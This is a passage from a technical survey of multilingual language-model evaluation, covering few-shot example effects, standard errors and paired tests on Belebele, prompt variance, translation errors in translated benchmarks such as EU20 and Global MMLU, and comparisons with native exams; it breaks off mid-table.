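More examples can also hurt. Liu, Koto and colleagues (2023), in *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?*, built a test of 2,313 proverbs in English, German, Russian, Bengali, Chinese and Indonesian. Each item is a short conversation that uses a proverb, followed by two readings of what the speaker means. In one, a person who missed a promotion but got a raise hears that half a loaf is better than none, and the right reading is that a raise is better than nothing. Guessing gives 50%. The team set aside 30 items per language as a pool for solved examples and drew five random sets from it for each few-shot score. The English results were:

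| Model | Zero-shot | Two-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | between 65% and 77% | 59.5% | 51.6% |
| mT0 13B | about 85% | 78.4% | 68.5% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 78.7% | 74.9% | 64.2% |

The first two zero-shot entries are approximate because they come from separate results for memorized and non-memorized proverbs. BLOOMZ's accuracy ended up close to chance. Accuracy was lower with five examples than with two in 17 of the 18 combinations of three models and six languages. The exception was BLOOMZ in Bengali, which stayed at about 50% throughout.

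Liu and colleagues suspected that prompt length was the cause, since every example includes a whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues also found that BLOOMZ and mT0 did far better zero-shot, and they attributed this to the models' training scheme. Neither explanation fully accounts for LLaMA-2, because the base version of LLaMA-2 70B did well on five-shot Belebele prompts, which are longer still. The two LLaMA-2 results don't contradict each other, because LLaMA-2 13B is a smaller model and the task is different. Together they show that a number of examples that suits one test can lower scores on another.

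Whether examples lower the score can also depend on the language. On PAWS-X, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, Zhang and colleagues found that four examples raised Llama 2's score by 2.3 points in Japanese and 1.3 in Korean but lowered it by 10.3 points in English. Relative to Japanese or Korean, English therefore scored about 12 points lower with four examples than with none.

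In a newer case, Al Ali and colleagues tested translation on FLORES-200 with five examples and, as on Belebele, no instruction. For chat models, they presented the examples as earlier turns of a conversation. The base version of Ministral 3 14B averaged a chrF++ of 47.1 into Italian, while the chat version averaged 18.7 because it often failed to follow the pattern and gave no translation. The chat versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 scored about the same as their base versions. One line of instruction might have recovered most of Ministral's loss, so its low score is not evidence that chat training destroyed its Italian.

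### Which examples, and in which language

Two evaluators who both use five examples will usually pick different ones, and the choice can affect scores. Lu and colleagues found that choosing five examples by similarity instead of at random added 5.3 points in Oro and 0.3 in Mauritian Creole. Here too, the effect was larger in a language that the model knew poorly.

If every test question shares the same examples, a longer test reduces the sampling error from the questions but not the error from the choice of examples. Averaging over several sets of examples reduces the latter. Suppose a model's Swahili score has a standard deviation of 2 points across random sets of five examples. The average over R independent sets then has a standard deviation of 2/√R, which is about 1.2 points for the three runs in the Belebele paper and 0.9 points for the five sets in the proverbs study. Giving each question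 its own random examples also reduces this error, because lucky and unlucky draws mostly cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues drew separate examples for each question, and their average scores on question-answering tests moved by less than 1 point between random seeds. They suggested that averaging over languages had made the spread small, and the separate draws probably helped too. We therefore can't tell from their figures how much a score in one language would depend on the choice of a single fixed set of examples. In the Komi-Yazva study, examples raised average quality, but scores for individual sentences usually varied more with examples than without.

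The language of the examples can also affect scores. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which examples in the test language often beat English ones, but English examples are easier to get. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) adds irrelevant sentences in various languages to a prompt with English examples. One comparison used 1,560 questions and two prompts, one with irrelevant sentences in English and the other with irrelevant sentences in Chinese. The model answered 215 questions correctly only with one prompt and 109 only with the other, a gap far too large to be chance. In another set-up, the same comparison gave 92 and 68, which chance could explain. Irrelevant text can therefore change a score, in some set-ups by several points.

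### Five by convention

Few papers test which number of examples suits their models and languages. They usually use five, for MMLU and Belebele as well as for translation. *Language Defaults Before Content* (November 2026) also uses five for translation, taken from the FLORES+ development set and fixed for each translation direction. The team stored the examples' identifiers so that it could rebuild the same prompts.

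Using a fixed number of examples keeps scores comparable between papers, and the studies from 2023 and 2025 suggest that scores in the better-resourced languages would change little beyond five or eight examples. But the same number is also used for languages where scores are still rising at that point. Among the ten languages in Lu and colleagues' study, Oro ranks ninth and Efik fifth with five random examples, while with 1,000 Oro ranks fourth and Efik eighth. Comparing chrF++ across languages is risky in any case, but the two rankings would lead to opposite conclusions about which of these languages Gemini handles better.

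Testing more settings can be expensive. Lu and colleagues spent more than $30,000 on access to commercial models, which few groups working on low-resource languages could afford. Expense is a weaker reason to limit testing of small open models. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B took about 8 seconds on a single GPU to translate 1,012 sentences in one direction with five examples. All the translation runs, which covered 32 FLORES+ directions and some extra data for three models, took about 0.6 GPU-hours. Ten different sets of examples would have taken about 6 GPU-hours, and a zero-shot run, which Zhang and colleagues recommend as a standard comparison, would have added less than one.

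## What 900 Belebele questions can show about two models

Two models can get different Belebele scores because of sampling error alone, even with the same prompt and the same solved examples. Suppose that model A answers 693 of the 900 questions correctly in Swahili (77.0%) and model B answers 666 (74.0%). Model A may be better at reading Swahili, or its lead may be due to chance in which questions were chosen. The lead needed to make chance an unlikely explanation depends on the number of questions and on how often only one of the two models answers correctly.

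### The error in one score

Imagine a very large pool of questions like Belebele's, of which a model would answer a share p correctly. Its score on one question from the pool is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The mean is p, and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent questions add up, so the number of correct answers out of n has variance n × p(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

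SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model whose true accuracy p is 75%, the standard error on n questions is 0.433/√n. With many questions, scores follow a normal distribution around p, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. Halving this 95% margin takes four times as many questions. The margin is 8.5 points for 100 questions, 2.8 points for Belebele's 900 and 0.7 points for MMLU's 14,000.

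The formula is old, but people who report benchmark scores often ignore it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that the industry prints the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead is statistically significant, and recommended printing the standard error in brackets under every score.

### Comparing the models question by question

The simplest way to judge A's lead is to combine the two standard errors. The standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.0 points here, so the lead must reach about 4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. A lead of 3 points is not significant. Requiring that the two error bars not overlap is a stricter test, because bars of 2.8 points on each side only separate at a gap of 5.7.

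This calculation treats the models as if they had taken different tests. In fact they answered the same 900 questions, so an evaluator can make a paired comparison, matching their answers item by item:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 612 | 81 |
| A wrong | 54 | 153 |

On 135 of the 900 questions, or 15%, one model is right and the other is wrong. The difference between their scores on each question is +1, −1 or 0, and its variance is the disagreement rate minus the square of the lead, or 0.15 − 0.03² = 0.149. The standard error of the lead is √(0.149/900), or 1.29 points, which gives a 95% margin of 2.5 points. The 95% interval for A's 3-point lead therefore runs from 0.5 to 5.5 points, which excludes zero.

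McNemar's test gives the same result using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, 81 in one direction and 54 in the other. The other 765 questions drop out because a question that both models get right, or both get wrong, doesn't show which is better. With the correction used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), the statistic is (|81 − 54| − 1)²/(81 + 54) = 5.0, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at 5%.

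The paired comparison is more precise because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If A's mistakes were independent of B's, the two would disagree on about 37% of the questions, and the paired margin would be back at 4 points. Two versions of the same model might disagree on only 5%, in which case a lead of 1.5 points would be enough to tell them apart.

Some leads are too small for any realistic test to confirm. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists close pairs of models on several benchmarks. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a Mistral model and Llama 3 8B disagreed on 241 questions. One was right on 121 of them and the other on 120, so it would take about 2.4 million questions to separate the two models. On HellaSwag, the p-value for another pair was 0.049 with the approximate version of McNemar's test and 0.054 with the exact one. Both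 values are too close to the usual 0.05 threshold to decide which model is better.

Outsiders often can't run a paired test, because developers publish average scores without each model's answers to the individual questions. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, therefore had to use an unpaired test to reanalyse a table from Meta's Llama 3 report that ranks nine models of that period by MMLU accuracy. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were significant on their own, but not after a correction for the 36 possible pairs of models. Because models tend to miss the same questions, a paired test might have found some of these gaps significant even after the correction.

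The 0.4-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on Global MMLU raises the same difficulty. In a single language with 14,000 questions, a gap of that size is significant only if the models disagree on fewer than about 6% of them, and Anthropic's averages don't show how often that happens.

### The smallest difference a test will usually find

A lead of 2.5 points is the smallest that passes the paired test on 900 questions. That doesn't mean the test will reliably detect a true lead of 2.5 points. If A's lead over the whole pool were exactly 2.5, chance would push the observed lead below the threshold about half the time. To find a true lead in 80% of tests, it has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. This gives the minimum detectable difference, where d is the disagreement rate:

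(1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n)

The table assumes two models near 75% that disagree on 15% of the questions. All figures are in percentage points.

| Questions | Margin of one score | Lead needed, separate error bars | Lead needed, paired | Minimum detectable difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| 900 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 14,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

On Belebele, the minimum detectable difference falls to 2.1 points if the models disagree on 5% of the questions and rises to 4.7 points if they disagree on 25%. Miller calculated how many questions a test needs to detect a given difference. To detect a 3-point lead 80% of the time between models whose per-question score differences have a variance of 1/9 (equivalent to about 11% disagreement), a test needs 969 independent questions. Miller concluded that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions,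 slightly more than Belebele's 900.

Benchmarks that cover many languages can have few questions in each. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items, or about 26 per language. At 25% disagreement and a stricter 1% significance level, two systems would have to differ by 33.5 points in one language for the test to usually detect the difference, so the paper does not rank systems by language.

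When a model writes out its answers, its score also varies by chance because it can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Asking each question several times and averaging the marks reduces this noise. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repetition doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, even unlimited repetition removes only two-thirds of the total variance.

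When a model answers with a single letter, an evaluator can remove this noise by recording the probability the model gives to the right letter. In the insect example, the model that put 31% on B would score 0.31 instead of 1. Scores computed this way are not comparable with ordinary accuracy.

### Two questions about one passage

The calculation so far assumes that the 900 questions are independent, but they share 488 passages, of which 412 have two questions each and 76 have one. A model that misreads a Swahili passage about insects may well get both questions about it wrong, so the second question adds less information than a question about a new passage would.

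Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. It starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of questions that share a passage:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

Here s_i and s_j are the scores (0 or 1) on two questions about the same passage, s̄ is the model's accuracy, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If the two answers tend to be right or wrong together, the products tend to add up to a positive number and the standard error grows. If the answers are unrelated, the products tend to cancel out, leaving roughly the ordinary standard error.

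Belebele's passages are so small that the correction reduces to one number. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two questions about the same passage. The 412 pairs, counted in both orders, give 824 terms, and the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (824/900) × ρ) = √(1 + 0.916ρ)

None of the work discussed here reports ρ for Belebele, but Miller's results for other tests give a range. On RACE-H, a set of English exam questions with about 3.3 questions per passage, clustering raised the standard error for Anthropic's models by a factor of 1.10, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.09. On DROP, with about 16 questions per passage, the factor was 3.05, which implies a ρ of about 0.54.

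| Correlation within a passage | Factor | Margin at 75% on Belebele |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| 0.09 (as on RACE-H) | 1.04 | 2.9 |
| 0.54 (as on DROP) | 1.22 | 3.5 |
| 1 (both always right or both wrong) | 1.38 | 3.9 |

RACE-H is more similar to Belebele because it is also a multiple-choice reading test, so the true correction for Belebele is probably small. For a paired comparison, the same formula applies to the differences between the models. A's 3-point lead stays significant unless the differences on two questions about the same passage have a correlation above about 0.45. That seems unlikely, because difficulty that a passage poses for both models cancels out of the difference.

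Clustering adds more noise to scores when a test's questions come from few sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, in which many mathematics problems are variants of one template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between programming tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.04. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the correlation for each test, but they can use results from earlier models. On SWE-bench, three earlier submissions were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one. An evaluator who can run only 100 Belebele questions should take them from 100 different passages.

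### Small tests and scores near 100%

The 1.96 rule relies on the bell curve, which fits badly when there are few questions or a model gets nearly all of them right. If a model answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, p(1 − p) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though the model might miss other questions. With 98 right out of 100, the interval runs from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%.

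Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve.) They simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true accuracy they had set, and counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that redraws the test questions at random many times, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

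Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which has been around since 1927. The ordinary interval uses the standard error at the observed score. Wilson's method looks for every true accuracy p that would make the observed score unsurprising and uses the standard error at that p. With observed accuracy a and z = 1.96, the interval is

[ a + z²/2n ± z × √( a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

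| Correct answers | Ordinary interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 98 of 100 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 675 of 900 | 72.2% to 77.8% | 72.1% to 77.7% |

At 75% accuracy on all 900 Belebele questions, the choice of interval makes no practical difference. The other recommended interval is Bayesian and starts by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%, almost the same as Wilson's.

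The interval around Belebele's human score is lopsided in the same way. Bandarkar and colleagues report a human score of 97.6% on only about 120 questions, with a 95% interval of 93.1% to 99.5%. A model that scores 95% in English therefore can't be said to read worse than the people who built the test.

Paired comparisons have the same weakness, because only the questions on which the two models disagree count. If they disagree on 15 of 100 questions, a difference is significant at the 5% level under the exact version of McNemar's test only if the split is at least 12 to 3, a lead of 9 points. The normal approximation puts the threshold at 7.6 points.

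### From these 900 questions to new ones

If each model always gives the same answer to the same question, A's lead of 27 correct answers on these 900 questions is exact. The margins above apply to the claim that A would also do better on new questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the wider pool generalized accuracy. It reports pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

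A published comparison on Belebele usually implies that one model is better at Swahili more broadly, because people want Swahili models for other tasks. But the margin of error covers only questions that the same annotators might have written about similar passages. The standard error can't show whether A's lead would extend to Swahili newspapers, so that remains a matter of judgment.

The calculation also assumes that neither model is contaminated. If some of A's 81 wins came from memorized answers, McNemar's test would still return a significant result.

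### More questions do not average out the prompt

All the margins so far hold the prompt fixed, so they can't show whether A would still lead with different instructions or another layout. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the prompt as another thing that an evaluator draws from a pool. For N questions and V prompts, the main terms in the variance of a score are

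σ²_question/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_interaction/(N × V)

The interaction term covers prompts that help on some questions and hurt on others. A longer test does not change the middle term, and neither does using a single set of solved examples.

Messing tried four prompts on MMLU questions in English, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. A spread like that suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points between prompts. Adding it to the sampling error at 75% accuracy gives these margins:

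| Questions | Counting questions only | One prompt | Average of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 14,000 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The choice of prompt adds little to the margin of error on Belebele, which is already large, but doubles it on MMLU. The small standard deviation also depends on keeping the prompts alike. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ended before giving an answer. Messing excluded it, but calculated that counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Averaging makes sense only over prompts that set the same task, so Belebele's lettered and label-free versions should have separate scores.

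A prompt changes the gap between two models only when it suits one better than the other. For example, Falcon 40B scored 3.9 points above LLaMA 65B with the Harness but 7.8 points below it with the Original program. Each comparison used 14,000 questions, so the margin of error from the choice of questions was little more than 1 point.

Suppose that A's lead over B varies with a standard deviation of 1 point from prompt to prompt. With a single prompt, the interval for the lead widens to between −0.2 and 6.2 points, so the lead is no longer significant. Averaging over four prompts narrows the interval to between 0.3 and 5.7 points. Four prompts require four times as many model calls, but Belebele has no more questions to add. Messing found that in this situation, using the remaining budget for more prompts roughly halved the error on MMLU compared with stopping at one.

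The variation between set-ups can be much larger than 1 point. Messing reanalysed results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, for 17 models under six harnesses. A harness is the program that gives an agent its instructions and tools. The effect of a harness on a particular model had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals, which reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, separated four pairs of neighbouring models, but Messing's intervals separated none once they included the variation between harnesses.

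Developers can also raise a model's reported score by choosing among prompts. If scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a developer who tries five prompts and reports only the highest score will gain about 0.8 points on average, twice the gap between the two Fable models.

### Averages over languages

One model's lead over another in Swahili is weak evidence that it also leads in Tamil or Finnish. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) ran four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on XQuAD, a parallel reading test, in 12 languages. A model's score had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points between languages, compared with an average of 0.7 to 1.5 points within a language, where the variation comes from the choice of questions and random differences between runs.

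The gap between two models also varies by language. One of the four, Clarus-7B, differed from Gemma 2 9B by 12.6 points in Spanish and by 9.0 points in the opposite direction in German. The difference was not significant in Arabic, Greek, Hindi or Romanian. The two models' averages over all 12 languages differed by 0.3 points.

The uncertainty of that average depends on which languages the claim covers. If it covers only these 12, the standard error is about 0.5 points, assuming that errors in different languages are independent. If the 12 stand for a larger set of languages, the standard error is the standard deviation of the gap across languages, 6.9 points, divided by √12, or 2.0 points. This is about four times as large, and asking more questions in the same languages would barely reduce it.

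Averaging over more languages reduces the standard error of the gap between models A and B. If the gap had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across languages, its average over Belebele's 122 language variants would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. That average would still be a poor guide to any single language. If A led by 3 points on average, B would be ahead in about a third of the languages. Testing each language separately creates another problem, since 122 tests at the 5% level will find about six significant gaps even between equally good models.

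Sälevä and colleagues also compared models that find names in text, using 61 datasets in 51 languages. Glot500, a multilingual model, scored 2.0 points higher when trained on all the datasets together than when trained on each one separately, a gap of 4.0 standard errors. With ten datasets drawn at random, the gap was only 1.4 standard errors. A study of only ten languages could easily have missed the improvement or found the opposite.

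A further limitation of a parallel benchmark is that it repeats the same questions in every language. Belebele's 109,800 rows contain only 900 different questions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of about 100 models and compared the estimates across translations. The average correlation between two languages was 0.52 on Global MMLU and 0.50 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. On MGSM, the correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. A question that is hard in one language is therefore often, but far from always, hard in another.

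Repeating a question in ten languages gives less information than asking ten different questions. Miller measured this effect on MGSM, whose 2,500 items are 250 problems in ten languages. The ordinary standard error was 0.86 points and the clustered one 1.62, so the 2,500 items were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. If answers on Belebele were as correlated across languages, its 109,800 rows would be equivalent to about 3,100.

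## Comparing languages on translated MMLU and on native exams

On 500 questions from MMLU, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 84.0% in English and 70.3% in Latvian. This gap of roughly 14 points has five possible causes. The model may be less capable in Latvian. Translation errors may leave some Latvian questions with no right answer, or with a different one. Some questions may depend on topics that people write about mostly in English, such as American law. The prompt or the scoring program may suit English better. Contamination may also widen the gap, if the questions leaked into the training data in English but not in Latvian.

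Etori, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LAG-MMLU*, gave eight leading models of the time the same questions in English, Latvian and Giriama, a Bantu language of coastal Kenya. A native speaker corrected a machine translation into Latvian, and native speakers translated the questions into Giriama by hand. These are five of the models, zero-shot and without instructions to reason first:

| Model | English | Latvian | Giriama | Gap, English to Latvian |
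|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92.8% | 88.8% | 70.8% | 4.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 78.2% | 54.8% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.0% | 70.3% | 51.4% | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 57.3% | 41.0% | 23.7 |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 49.3% | 35.6% | 30.7 |

All the models received the same Latvian text, so most of the gap between Mistral Large's 31-point loss and o1's 4-point loss must come from the models rather than from translation errors. o1's small loss suggests that faulty Latvian questions lowered scores by only a few points, although a strong model can sometimes work out what a garbled question meant. The same estimate isn't possible for Giriama, because even o1 lost 22 points there.

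A model can do worse in one language without lacking the knowledge. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on MMLU and a second benchmark. It attributes most of the gap to confidence that transfers poorly between languages, rather than to a consistent pull towards wrong answers. A model may lean towards the right answer in both languages but choose it less reliably in one.

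### Prompts and scoring programs that suit English

Etori and colleagues also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with five solved examples and instructions to reason before answering. Its English score rose 1.4 points to 85.4%, while its Latvian score rose 9.6 points to 79.9%. The gap shrank from 13.7 points to 5.5 with the same model and translations. Because the run added the examples and the reasoning together, it can't show which helped more.

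Scoring programs can have an even larger effect. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French on MGSM, the parallel set of 250 school mathematics problems, with a widely used scoring program from the data science site Kaggle. The program deletes commas, treats a dot as a decimal point and drops any zeros after it. French writers may put a dot between thousands and a comma before decimals, so the program reads a correct "2.000" (2,000) as 2 and a correct "12,00" (12) as 1200, and marks both wrong.

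Adapting the scoring program to French numbers raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. After both changes, the gap to English had fallen from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three problems. Gemma 3 27B's Bengali score rose from 45.2% to 91.2%, mainly because the new program could read Bengali numerals.

The corrections probably bias the results towards a small gap between languages. Peter and colleagues looked for translation errors among the questions that most strong models had failed, retranslated them with Gemini 2.5 Pro and repeated the process until models could solve them, so they may have discarded some wordings that were correct but hard. Many of the errors were real, though. One German version gave a discount on each additional glass, while the English gave it on every second glass. Some gaps also remained after the corrections. The small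 open model GPT-OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili, which is much better evidence of weaker ability than GPT-5's original French score was.

### Errors in a machine-translated suite

EU20 contains five English benchmarks, including MMLU, machine-translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. No human translator checked the results. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) searched EU20 for errors. They first looked for missing text and misplaced items, then estimated the quality of each translation with a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. Finally, they had three language models mark the errors in each item, and counted an error only if at least two of the models agreed.

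The first step found few broken items in MMLU: 678 of its 280,840 translated test questions had a missing field. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short text, fared worse. About 3% of its English items had empty answer options in at least one language, probably because DeepL struggled with sentence fragments. The other two steps found larger differences between the tests:

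| Test | Median quality estimate, range over 20 languages | Items without an agreed error |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 0.97–0.98 | 72.6% |
| MMLU | 0.83–0.94 | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.79–0.92 | 65.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.80–0.90 | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.42–0.65 | 19.3% |

Between 150 and 322 of every thousand translated MMLU questions had an error of meaning, depending on the language, and the judges rated about four in five of these errors as major. Translations into Germanic and Romance languages generally had fewer errors than those into Baltic and Balkan languages. A ranking of languages by their EU20 scores therefore partly reflects how well DeepL translates into each one.

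The study also found that the few-shot examples differed between languages. The English version of ARC draws them from the same subset as the question, easy or hard, but the translated versions mix the two subsets. Few-shot ARC scores in English and in any other EU20 language therefore come from slightly different tests, even where the translation is perfect.

### What the errors cost

In a second paper, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), the same group measured how much the errors lower scores, which their earlier study had not done. They used 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K and almost 5,000 answers from eight models. For every item they recorded whether the translation contained an error, whether the English original was flawed, and whether the model answered the English version correctly.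 They then used a regression to estimate the effect of a translation error, holding the model, language and test constant.

A translation error lowered the chance of a right answer by 5.6 to 7.5 points, depending on which model had marked the errors. Among questions that the model got right in English, the loss was 6.1 to 10.7 points. GPT-5.2, the judge that agreed best with professional translators, found at least one error in 63% of cases, with an average loss of 6.8 points each. Multiplying the two gives the loss on the whole test:

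0.63 × 6.8 ≈ 4.3 points

If a model scored 85% in English and 70% in a European language on such a test, translation errors would account for roughly 4 points of the 15-point gap. This estimate is based on correlations. Sentences that are hard to translate may also be hard for a model to understand, and the regression can only partly separate the two effects.

The share of faulty items also depends heavily on the judge. The first study found an agreed error in about a third of MMLU questions, while GPT-5.2 found some error in nearly two-thirds of the items in the second. Barth and Rehm (2025), in *Multilingual European Language Models*, cite an earlier manual check of EU20 that put the rate at no more than 2.3%, but it covered only items with suspiciously low quality estimates. GPT-5.2's marks matched the professional translators' only moderately, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.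 Only one translator marked each language, so nobody knows how closely two would have agreed.

When Thellmann and colleagues used the regression to predict scores without translation errors, every model gained between 1 and 4.6 points and the ranking stayed almost the same. Translation errors are therefore a bigger problem for comparing two languages than for comparing two models in the same language.

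Global MMLU has more human input than EU20, but less than its description suggests. A language needed only 50 human-checked questions to join the volunteer-edited group, and volunteers edited an average of 362 of the 14,000 questions per language. The 11 languages in this group and the 16 fully machine-translated ones account for 27 of the 41 translations, all of them mostly unedited output from Google Translate.

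### Translated style

Even an error-free translation can contain traces of the original language in its wording and sentence structure, which linguists call translationese. Barth and Rehm note that translationese can lower the quality of a test. They also note that annotators who stay close to the English keep the questions equally difficult but may keep more of the English style.

Translated style can also raise scores. Singh and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same MMLU questions in French, Korean and Yoruba. Models generally did better on the human version in French, but in Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did much better on the machine version. Singh and colleagues suspect that much of the Yoruba text in the models' training data was itself machine-translated, so the machine version resembled it more closely. If so, a machine-translated benchmark makes the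 gap between English and Yoruba look smaller than it would be for questions written by Yoruba speakers. Translation errors lower scores, and a single score isn't enough to tell which effect was stronger.

### Questions tied to one culture

Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions in English, 50 from each subject, to find out how many depend on a particular culture. At least three annotators read each question and marked whether answering it required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. If half or more agreed on a mark, the question counted as culturally sensitive. This group contained 792 questions (28%), and the other 2,058 were classed as culturally agnostic. Regional knowledge was the most common reason, and 84.9% of the regional marks referred to North America or Europe.

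One question in the sample used by Etori and colleagues quotes a children's rhyme, "In 1492, Columbus sailed the ocean blue", and requires the word "blue". A model can answer in English by completing the rhyme. The Latvian and Giriama translations are accurate but don't rhyme, and Latvian children don't learn the verse. A wrong answer in Latvian is therefore weak evidence that a model is poor at the language.

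All 14 models that Singh and colleagues tested nevertheless scored higher on average on the sensitive questions than on the agnostic ones. For the large open models, the averages were 66.8% and 61.6%. This is mostly because science and mathematics, where models were weaker, make up 45% of the agnostic questions and 3% of the sensitive ones. On a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language, the sensitive questions were harder. In both versions, scores varied more between languages on the sensitive questions than on the agnostic ones.

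Model rankings also varied more on the sensitive questions. In each language, an average of 5.7 of the 14 models ranked differently on the sensitive set than on all 2,850 questions, compared with 3.4 on the agnostic set. Culture may explain this difference, but so may the sizes of the two sets. The agnostic set contains 72% of the full sample, so its ranking is bound to be similar to the full ranking. The sensitive set has only 792 questions and therefore a larger sampling error, about 3.3 points either way at 65% accuracy. Drawing random sets of 792 questions and counting the rank changes would show how many to expect by chance.

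A more direct way to find problem questions is to look for those whose difficulty changes in translation. If a model is simply weaker in Swahili, all questions should become harder by a similar amount. Dhar and colleagues used the questions with the most stable difficulty to put English and each other language on a common scale, then looked for questions that had shifted more than the rest. On Global MMLU, 32% of the tested questions had shifted, and 69% had in Swahili. Across Global MMLU and MGSM, the shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 38 percentage points for a typical affected question.

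All six languages in that comparison (German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Swahili and Chinese) are in the part of Global MMLU that was professionally translated or edited, so human translation doesn't solve the problem. Science questions kept their order of difficulty better than others, which fits the idea that culture plays a part, but the method can't identify the cause of a shift. Dhar and colleagues also used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models might have trouble with fewer of these questions.

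### Translated MMLU against local exams

Developers could avoid both translation errors and American content by testing models on questions originally written in each language, but most use translated MMLU instead. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (October 2026) tested how well translated MMLU substitutes for such tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They ran 29 models, from under 2 to over 70 billion parameters, on seven native tests and on a DeepL translation of 2,800 MMLU questions (2,701 in Norwegian).

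Strong models tend to do well on every test, so two rankings can agree even if the tests measure different things. The team therefore used a regression to predict each model's native score from its size and its Belebele score in the same language. Belebele stands for language ability here, because its answers are in the passage. The team then added the translated MMLU score:

native score = a + b × log(size) + c × Belebele + d × translated MMLU

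If the last term improves the prediction, translated MMLU measures something that size and reading ability don't capture, presumably knowledge that also matters for the native test. To measure locality, the team had GPT-5.2 label every question as culturally sensitive or agnostic. They first compared its labels with those of three human annotators on 500 questions and found 90.6% agreement.

| Native test | Language | Questions | Rank agreement with translated MMLU | Variation explained by adding MMLU | Evidence |
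|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish | 545 | 0.89 | 12.8% | Robust |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 534 | 0.87 | 7.6% | Robust |
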